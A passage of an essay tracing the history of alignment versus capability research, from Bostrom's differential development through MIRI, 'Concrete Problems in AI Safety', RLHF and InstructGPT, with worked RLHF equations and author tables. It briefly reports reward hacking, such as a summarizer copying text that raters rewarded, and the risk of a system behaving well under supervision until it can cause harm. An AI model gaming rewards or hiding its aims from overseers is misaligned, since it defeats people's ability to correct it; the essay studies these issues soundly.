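# Do alignment advances come from the same research as capability advances?

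## The idea that safety research should come first, 2002–2018

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more tasks, or to do them better or more cheaply. Many people who worry about advanced AI have hoped to speed up alignment research relative to capability research, which makes sense only if the two are at least partly different. The history of chatbots makes that hard to assume. In the late 2010s, researchers with safety motives developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, which turned language models into a mass product.

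### Terms

If a robot cleans offices, stopping it from switching off its own camera so that it no longer sees any mess is alignment research, while getting it to learn mopping in a tenth of the practice time is capability research. The distinction is blurry because the robot's owner also intends it to mop well, and researchers later disagreed about where to draw the line. Classifying research by its purpose at least leaves its effects as a separate question.

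A capability side effect is a gain in general capability from safety work. If a new method trains the robot on fewer human judgments of its tidiness, so that people can make each one more carefully, it will also reduce the number of judgments needed to train robots for other jobs. Much of the literature calls this a "capabilities externality", the term used in *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an AI safety textbook. The net effect on safety is hard to work out. In the textbook's example, more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers, but may also become better at deceiving people.

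An alignment tax is the performance, money or time that developers lose by making a system aligned. If the robot cleans ten rooms an hour, but only eight when it has to ask before throwing things away, the tax is a fifth of its output. The tax is negative if asking first saves so much rework that the robot finishes eleven rooms an hour, and its maker will then want the safety feature for ordinary commercial reasons.

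Two lines of research can be "the same" because they share methods, because they share people and laboratories, or because they share inputs (trained models and computing power). In practice, they may share some of these but not others. For example, a mathematician who never works with neural networks may prove a theorem that capability researchers later use, and an engineer at an AI company may use its largest model to study a question with no commercial value.

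Timing needs the same care. A technique has a date of proposal, when someone first described it; a date of demonstration, when someone first showed it working; and a date of adoption, when developers first used it in leading models. Each can fall before or after the capability it governs arrives. Judging a technique requires knowing both its timing and whether it shares methods with capability research. For anyone who wants safety to come first, a technique that shares those methods but was ready years ahead is more encouraging than one that nobody could test until the dangerous system existed.

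### Differential progress

The idea that safety should come first is older than any of the alignment techniques. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a philosopher's survey of threats to human survival, argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it. Imperfect enforcement of a ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines that can survive in the wild could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order, so Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of others.

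Bostrom's examples came from nanotechnology and biology. He argued that defences against hostile nanomachines should be in place before many independent powers can build the machines, and that governments should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In these examples the protective technology is separate from the dangerous one, so developing the first does not also produce the second.

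Bostrom also described a middle category of developments that advance offence and defence equally. He wrote that these are neutral for security unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes them, in which case they improve security by widening that country's lead. Much of the later argument about alignment techniques concerns whether they belong in this category and who counts as responsible.

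AI was not on Bostrom's list of technologies to hold back. He thought superintelligence had its own dangers, but that people would have to face them at some point anyway, and that getting it early could help with the other risks. For instance, it could advise on policy and shorten the period between dangerous nanomachines and adequate defences. The 2002 paper therefore favoured developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but it did not propose that AI safety should come before AI capability.

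In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened Bostrom's idea from technology to knowledge. They called for differential intellectual progress, which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, this meant that work on the scientific and philosophical problems of safety should outpace work on capability, so that people would know how to build a safe superhuman system before they knew how to build just any superhuman system.

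The strategy is harder to carry out for knowledge than for technology. A vaccine is of limited use to someone building a weapon, but an insight into how a machine can reason well about an unfamiliar world is useful to anyone who builds such machines, whatever their purpose.

If a project lets people learn how to control some kind of AI *a* years sooner, but also makes that AI exist *b* years sooner, the margin between the two dates grows by *a* − *b* years. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, safety gains two years on capability, though everyone also has one year less to do other things, such as write laws. With *a* = *b*, the project is neutral in Bostrom's sense. If *b* is larger than *a*, the project does harm on this measure. Both numbers are relative to what would have happened without the project, so if a rival would have published the same idea six months later, neither is likely to be much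 more than half a year.

So the strategy rests on the assumption that safety work is separable enough from capability work to keep *b* small, and that people can do it before the systems it concerns exist. If they can't, *a* will be small too.

### Two early programs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote both parts of the assumption into its criteria for choosing problems. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They did not think good test results could justify confidence in such a system. As a warning, they described an evolutionary algorithm assigned to make an oscillator. It instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. No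 simulation containing only the "relevant" parts would have produced this solution. They argued that a superintelligent system would find far stranger ways to achieve its goals, so its designers would need a formal understanding of why it should behave well outside the test.

That led them to mathematics. One of their problems was logical uncertainty, or how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to claims that it could in principle prove or refute. Another was naturalized induction, or how an agent should learn about a world that contains and computes the agent. The standard theory doesn't cover this case because it places the learner outside its environment. A third, now well known as the shutdown problem, was to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button but has no reason to cause or prevent the press. MIRI's *Our new technical research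 agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers on problems of this sort.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that people could make progress on immediately, whether smarter-than-human AI was ten years away or a hundred. They left out areas that already had plenty of researchers, including program verification, which they considered crucial. They also avoided problems that people could safely leave to future AI systems. They wanted "focused" tools, useful for designing aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general, because otherwise powerful systems might arrive long before the means to use them safely.

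Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that their own topics might fail this last test. They noted that some readers thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like generic AI theory, and they agreed that progress "might indeed make it easier to design intelligent systems in general." Their favourite analogy also suggests this. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere mechanism could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution that searches a tree of possible moves, and Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. But chess programs came to play well by using tree search, so Shannon's contribution was capability research by the definitions above.

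Their defence was that engineers might reach superintelligence with heuristics they barely understood but could not align it without the theory, so publishing the theory would help alignment more. For the first few years this looked right about *b*. MIRI's work drew on logic and probability theory and required no large trained models, and the *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison* described it as mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce. Overlap in methods, people and inputs was about as low as it has ever been. The value of *a* was much harder to see, because the theory did not yet apply to any system that engineers were building. In July 2016 MIRI itself hedged, renaming the agenda to distinguish it from a second one that it planned to pursue in parallel.

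How far MIRI followed a plan of differential progress is open to dispute. In the critical retrospective *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that the idea did little to guide MIRI's choices. Ngo says it began as a background consideration and became important only as the field filled with people who justified research by its expected consequences. Ngo also believes that MIRI once meant to build advanced AI itself from its own theory, though commenters on an earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, dispute this. If Ngo is right, the theory was partly a capability program from the start. The "focused" criterion of 2014 is evidence that differential progress did guide MIRI, since it describes the same idea without using the term.

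The other program started from ordinary machine learning. Six researchers, three at Google Brain and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) about accidents, cases where a designer intended one task but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They thought that debates about superintelligence often became needlessly speculative, and that one could study the same difficulties in existing systems. They sorted five problems by where the designer's work had gone wrong and illustrated each with a cleaning robot.

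| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things that matter | Knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Covers a mess with something it cannot see through |
| Scalable oversight | The true objective costs too much to check often | Throws away a phone as if it were a candy wrapper |
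| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error does damage | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The setting differs from the training data | Uses factory-floor methods in an office |

The proposals for scalable oversight show how close this work was to capability research. An office-cleaning robot's real objective might be how happy the user would be after hours of inspecting the office, which nobody can measure for every training run. Amodei and colleagues suggested studying a simpler version of the problem, semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward on only a small share of its attempts but still has to do well on all of them. One solution is to train a second model to predict the reward and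 use its predictions wherever the real reward is missing. They proposed first showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, to see whether it would learn nearly as fast as an agent that always sees the reward. Atari games would come next, then tasks where a person supplies the rewards directly.

That is close to a description of RLHF, and it dates from 2016, before modern chatbots existed. But the proposal did not come entirely from safety researchers. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that Christian Daniel and colleagues had already studied a version with direct human feedback in *Active Reward Learning*, a 2014 robotics paper.

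They also expected the method to spread. They wrote that a good approach to semi-supervised reinforcement learning would probably be useful "independent of its relevance to safety". Learning which side effects to avoid, they added, might help a robot transfer its training to new tasks, and speech recognition that can detect its own uncertainty "would obviously have practical value". They also noted that reward hacking already made engineers work harder to get good performance out of existing systems. They offered these practical benefits as a reason to take up the work, whereas MIRI's criteria treated such usefulness as a defect.

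One argument for their approach is that problems already occurring in working systems can be studied experimentally, whereas work on reward hacking had until then been mostly theoretical. A method with a negative tax also needs no persuasion or regulation to be adopted. The drawback is a larger *b*, which the 2016 paper does not try to estimate. The area was also already crowded. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), the taxonomy came out of a survey of 170 papers, and Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems.

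Alignment and capabilities research also shared people. Two of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 were John Schulman, who worked mainly on reinforcement learning algorithms and later on the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei, who went on to lead the scaling of OpenAI's language models, as Ngo recounts. *What just happened?* treats the 2016 paper as an early step towards an approach to alignment that ended up advancing capabilities. That reading is hostile and has the benefit of hindsight, but the paper itself said that handling the problems it described well would lead to more useful AI systems.

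### MIRI stops publishing by default

By 2018 MIRI had come to worry about side effects from its own, far more abstract research. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that MIRI would release them only after an explicit decision to do so, usually because of a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall.

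Soares explained the worry by comparing alignment theory to interval arithmetic and to probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the rounding error can be. Working out how to do this takes careful thought, but the method will never make ordinary calculations faster. If alignment theory is like this, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. If alignment theory is like probability theory, publishing it could speed up capability research in ways nobody can foresee. Soares found this quite plausible and thought it might take years to learn which kind of insight one had. He considered alignment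 and capability work "close enough neighbors" that many ideas near alignment counted as potentially relevant to capabilities until someone had shown them to be harmless.

The danger of publishing MIRI's ideas depended on how soon general AI would arrive. If deep learning was already very close to general AI, the ideas would have little time to influence capability research, and the case for secrecy would be weaker. Soares was unwilling to adopt a policy of openness that was safe only if general AI came soon.

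The new research also gave more cause for concern than the old. As part of it, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small corrections. It wanted new foundations for optimization that would be as broadly applicable but easier to understand and align. Soares was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or cost, and said the work would not be used to classify images any time soon. Still, a general-purpose replacement for gradient descent would be a way to build AI as well as to make it safe.

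Fear of side effects had already changed how people at MIRI worked. Soares reported that researchers shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would leave the room. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Anna Salamon, by then on MIRI's board, recalled that the group had "tried paranoidly" to make sure it was not dangerous before releasing it. She described it as having no practical engineering in it at all.

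The policy is limited evidence of overlap. It shows what researchers expected, and according to the same post, machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or MIRI's decision theory. Several of the reasons for secrecy had nothing to do with capabilities: MIRI was in a hurry, writing for outsiders took time, and Soares doubted that half-formed ideas would help them much. Secrecy also means that outsiders cannot check whether the unpublished results would have helped anyone build stronger systems. The policy does show that the group with perhaps the best claim to a separate science of alignment did not trust that separation enough to rely on it when deciding what to publish.

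Soares expected this to hurt recruitment and funding and to reduce feedback from other scientists. He conceded that it would also hurt collaboration with the few outsiders working on the same problems. In the post, he named one researcher elsewhere, Paul Christiano, as taking "a straight shot at the core problems." Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, was then at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues were training models on human feedback and publishing the results.

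## Learning from human feedback and the scaling of language models, 2015–2020

By 2015 Christiano had settled on what he considered the simplest plausible strategy for alignment. People would rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and developers would train the system to take the actions people rated highly. MIRI was trying to state formally what an aligned agent should want, whereas Christiano's strategy only required people to recognize good behaviour.

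He expected the simple version to fail eventually, because the consequences of an action can be hard to judge and a capable system might behave well under supervision until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. He was more interested in possible fixes, such as having AI systems help the human judges. But these fixes also involved training on expensive human judgments, so that training had to work first.

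Before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, and so did many alignment researchers. The obstacle was the number of human judgments it required. People can reuse the labels on a million photographs to train any number of image classifiers, but judgments of a system's own behaviour go out of date as the system learns, so people have to keep making new ones. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of practice. If an agent needed 1,000 hours of play to learn a video game, and a person rated every second of it, that would take 3.6 million ratings.

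Christiano's ideas for reducing the amount of human feedback needed came from ordinary machine learning. In 2015 he suggested training a second model to predict people's ratings, and asking people only about the cases where their answer would be most informative. He expected this research to be continuous with existing work on learning from partly labelled data, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also grouped it with that work a year later. RLHF therefore shared methods with capability research before anyone had built it.

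When Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered using a program in place of the human judge. That would have been enough to show that the method needs few enough judgments to be practical. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that an experiment with real people would be more convincing.

### How RLHF works

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. To apply RLHF to such a model, developers first have it write two answers to the same prompt, then ask a person which is better rather than for a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people are much better at giving consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

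Next, the developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). To connect these numbers to people's choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

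Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess players' Elo ratings. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the difference is 1, and the implied chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%.

The developers then compare this prediction with what the person actually chose. Writing *y*⁺ for the answer the person preferred and *y*⁻ for the other one, the loss that training tries to reduce is

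loss(r) = −(average over all comparisons of) log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the person chose A, this comparison contributes −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the person chose B, it contributes −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the scores the other way nearly three times as hard, because the prediction was worse.

In the last step, the reward model takes over from the people. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The difficulty is that the reward model has learned from a limited range of text, so its scores become unreliable for text unlike anything people compared. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original language model:

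R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, ρ(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made answer A 20 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the reward for A falls from 1.2 to 0.9. Averaged over all answers, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training therefore maximizes the average reward minus β KL(π, ρ).

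The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used to check their results:

ideal π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

If the original model is equally likely to give A and B, and β is 0.5, the ideal trained model gives A exp(2) times as often as B, or about seven times as often. This factor multiplies the original odds, so if the original model gave A once for every 10,000 times it gave B, the trained model would give A only about seven times for every 10,000. A smaller β would raise that number, but it would also let the model drift toward outputs for which the scores mean little. In practice, RLHF mostly selects among things that a model can already do, and it has few good outputs to select from if the original model writes badly.

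### From backflips to summaries

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind started with Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. They trained agents to play the games and control the robots without showing the agents their real scores. Contractors compared pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. The contractors knew nothing about the algorithm and had only a sentence or two describing the task.

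On eight robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match agents that trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, agents improved substantially on most of the seven games, but the one playing Qbert never beat the first level. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the standard algorithm Christiano and colleagues used for comparison. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, and the contractors gave it credit for getting close. Each result with real people came from a single training run, so each is fairly weak evidence on its own.

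In the most striking result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. Nobody knew how to write a reward function for a backflip, so there was no true reward to compare the result with. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues put the cost at about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the US minimum wage. These figures answered the objection about cost, at least for games and simulated robots.

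Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that little of their method was new. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that they gathered feedback much as Aaron Wilson and colleagues had proposed in 2012. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had been training agents on human feedback since 2009 in a framework called TAMER. The reinforcement learning algorithms were also standard. Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, led the development of the one they used for robots and of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which later became the usual choice for language models. Christiano and colleagues said their key contribution was scale. Earlier experiments had used small problems or hand-designed features, while theirs used deep neural networks, robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and games.

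Safety researchers are therefore better credited with making learning from human preferences practical than with inventing it. They may still have brought it forward by some years, since the earlier work had been available for most of a decade without anyone scaling it up in this way.

Christiano wanted to work on language next, because people express complicated goals in words and his planned repairs required systems that people could talk to. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford, who worked on language models at OpenAI. The prototype used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory. The results did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but it took until September 2019.

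Language models improved a great deal in the meantime. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models. Radford and three colleagues used it in 2018 for GPT-1, which they trained on a large body of ordinary text and then adapted to particular tasks. GPT-2 followed in 2019. RLHF was ready before language models were good enough to use it on. The failed prototype was one informal attempt, and a larger effort might have got useful results from LSTMs. But the failure is what we would expect from the ideal solution above, because reweighting the outputs of a model that writes poorly gives poor text.

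Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In one of two kinds of task, the model continued a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people picked the best of four continuations. After about 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's at least 86% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model wrote strings of repeated words.

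The second task, summarizing news articles and Reddit posts, went less well. The model learned what the raters rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. After 60,000 human choices, it mostly copied whole sentences, in 71% of cases for Reddit and 98% for news. Raters preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, though they liked the first three sentences of the post slightly better than the model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some were checking for copied text because it was quick. Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries, 26 were accurate, against 8 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

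An accident in this project shows that the method can train a model toward bad goals as well as good ones. A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model still wrote fluent English but was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. Raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text very heavily, and the model soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, warned that someone could deliberately misuse the method, for example to make a model more manipulative. In Bostrom's terms, that puts RLHF close to the middle category of developments that help offence and defence equally.

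Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the problem with the raters by collecting comparisons in large batches, answering raters' questions in a shared chat room and checking their work throughout. In the 2019 project, the hired raters and the researchers had agreed on the best of four samples only about 40% of the time. This time the raters chose between two summaries and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

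"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) used larger models than earlier work, built in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The smaller model learned from 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times its size, which had only imitated human-written summaries, 43% of the time. Part of this gain came from writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. The models also summarized news articles well without having trained on any.

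This is a large negative alignment tax, meaning that the safety work also improved capability. A developer who wanted good summaries could get them from a model a tenth of the size. However, the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days, and the comparisons took raters thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test whether spending the same money on more human-written summaries would have worked as well.

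Ziegler and colleagues had written that learning from human judgments of language was "important both from a capability and safety perspective", and argued that dialogue systems in particular would need it. Stiennon and colleagues put safety first among their motives but said the techniques would work for almost any task where people can judge the output. In 2019 Florian Böhm and colleagues independently trained a summarizer on a reward model fitted to human ratings. Had OpenAI's group stopped in 2018, a basic form of RLHF for language would have appeared at about the same time anyway, though with smaller models.

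Pretrained models also mattered for the quality of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Safety researchers who wanted a more accurate reward model therefore had a good reason to want bigger language models.

### The safety team and the scaling of language models

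Amodei, who started the AI company Anthropic with other former OpenAI employees in 2021, has said that RLHF on language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up" at OpenAI. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the company's founders, he explained that the existing models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of." He said the founders still believed that safety and scaling were intertwined in this way.

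Chris Olah, another founder and a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave a second reason in the same Anthropic conversation. He said the scaling work was done partly within the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI, because the team thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. This forecasting mainly produced a set of "scaling laws", published in January 2020, which relate a language model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

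Amodei explained the idea in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Each time developers double a model's size, its error in predicting the next token falls by a similar amount. Particular skills can still appear abruptly. In his example, a model with 5 billion parameters always fails to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion gets the answer right 70 or 80% of the time. He thought this was worth studying for safety reasons, because future systems might also change suddenly. But a reliable forecast that larger models will be better also gives anyone with enough money a reason to build them.

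These recollections come from people who now run a company that sells large models, so they have an interest in presenting scaling as safety work. An interview Amodei gave the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 is better evidence. As Hao recounts in *Empire of AI* (2025), he told her he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, one that people could give feedback on. GPT-1 was too limited for that. He and Radford began working together. Radford assembled a larger dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively larger models, up to the full GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Amodei's account fits the failed prototype of 2017 and predates Anthropic.

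The author lists show how many people worked on both.

| Researcher | Papers on human feedback | Papers on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2017, 2019, 2020 | none |
| Dario Amodei | 2017, 2019, 2020 | GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| Tom Brown | 2017, 2019 | GPT-3 |
| Daniel Ziegler | 2019, 2020 | GPT-3 |
| Jeffrey Wu | 2019, 2020 | GPT-2, GPT-3 |
| Alec Radford | 2019, 2020 | GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 |
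| Ilya Sutskever | none | GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 |

Five of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper on human feedback also worked on GPT-3, including Brown, the first of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors. Author lists don't show how much each person did, or why. Still, it would be hard to find another safety technique whose developers overlapped so much with the people building the system it was meant for. On his website, Amodei says he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-invented RLHF.

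The table also shows that RLHF cannot have been the only reason for scaling. None of GPT-1's four creators had worked on the 2017 feedback experiments. Radford had been studying what language models learn from large amounts of text since at least early 2017, when he, Sutskever and a colleague found that a model trained on product reviews had learned to represent sentiment. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believed in scale for its own sake. OpenAI would probably have trained larger language models without a safety team, though perhaps more slowly.

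Amodei's explanation fits GPT-3 less well than GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and nobody needed a model that large for the RLHF experiments of the time. The largest model that Stiennon and colleagues trained with human feedback in 2020 had 6.7 billion, and that was already expensive. Bigger models could have helped with the more ambitious plans for AI systems to assist human judges, since Ziegler and colleagues had noted that the language models of 2019 were unlikely to be ready for those. But in Hao's account, other motives mattered more. Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a supercomputer containing 10,000 graphics processors, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for a single model. He had come to think that scaling language models might be the fastest path to general AI. He argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible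 but delay release, which would lengthen its lead over other developers.

This resembles Bostrom's argument about widening a responsible actor's lead. Some of Amodei's colleagues preferred a more gradual approach, which they considered more scientific and predictable. The rest of the leadership backed Amodei for their own reasons. According to Hao, Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

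Amodei's later accounts are also broader than his remark about RLHF. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3 his group believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that they would also need alignment, because scaling alone does not tell a model what its values are. He described large models to the Future of Life Institute as infrastructure, comparable to a computing cluster, and said that what developers do on top of them decides whether the direction is safe. That would make building the models neutral and the safety work a pure gain, except that other people can build on the same infrastructure, or copy it, without doing the safety work.

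OpenAI had meant to use its lead for safety, but that lead began to draw in competitors soon after the company opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Hao reports that GPT-3 drew researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies towards large language models, although most of their executives did not commit serious money until ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, brought the argument for scaling to DeepMind. He had led the OpenAI team that first applied human feedback to language models, and shortly after moving to DeepMind in October 2019 he circulated a memo on the benefits of scaling them up. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into the idea.

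RLHF and scaling look quite different when measured by *a*, the number of years by which a project brings forward control of a system, and *b*, the number of years by which it brings forward the system itself. RLHF made models more useful, but its ingredients were already public and others were close to the same result, so *a* and *b* are probably both small for the basic method. Scaling required a great deal of money, a supercomputer and people willing to bet both on one model, and few organizations had all three in 2019. If the safety team sped anything up by a large amount, it was probably scaling. Christiano, who defends his work on RLHF, has said that safety-minded people's involvement in training language models is a stronger argument against the group's influence than RLHF itself.

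The group broke up soon afterwards. At the beginning of 2021, seven people, including Amodei and Olah, left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Christiano left to return to theory. By then he considered the summarization method close to ready for production. Some of his former team, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, were already working to apply it to the models OpenAI sold.

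## Human feedback becomes a product, 2021–2023

In January 2021, OpenAI's customers got their first model trained on human guidance. Lowe's team had taught it only to imitate answers that contractors wrote, without using a reward model. A year later, 19 months after GPT-3 became available, the company made a fuller version, InstructGPT, the default for developers using its language models. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Lowe and his colleague Jan Leike called this the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. Human feedback reached the product well after the capability it was meant to govern, although researchers had shown it working on language before GPT-3 existed.

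### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and a likely continuation of a request is often not a response to it. When researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, though it did answer in about half of its attempts.

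In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to correct this in three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, most of which contractors had also written, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Ranking saves effort because ordering nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to score well on the reward model, using 31,000 customer prompts that needed no human labels.

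Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Better prompting closed part of that gap without further training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before GPT-3's prompts, and when the best text they found was added, contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. On tasks where answers should have used only the supplied material, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

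The small model probably won largely because of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. On open-ended tasks, a small model that attempts the task can easily beat a large one that goes off topic.

The results on safety in the narrower sense were mixed. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and about the same number when it didn't. When the prompt asked for bias, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. During training, the contractors had prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation. Obedience improved most, and it is both alignment and capability, since the model did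 more of what customers asked at a fraction of GPT-3's size.

Training the largest InstructGPT model also took far less compute than training GPT-3, at 60 petaflop/s-days against 3,640. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second sustained for a day.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. This was a financial reason to work on alignment, and it didn't depend on any interest in safety.

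### Measuring the alignment tax

Training on customers' prompts made GPT-3 worse at several standard academic tests. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: questions about a passage | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: counting and comparing facts in a passage | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
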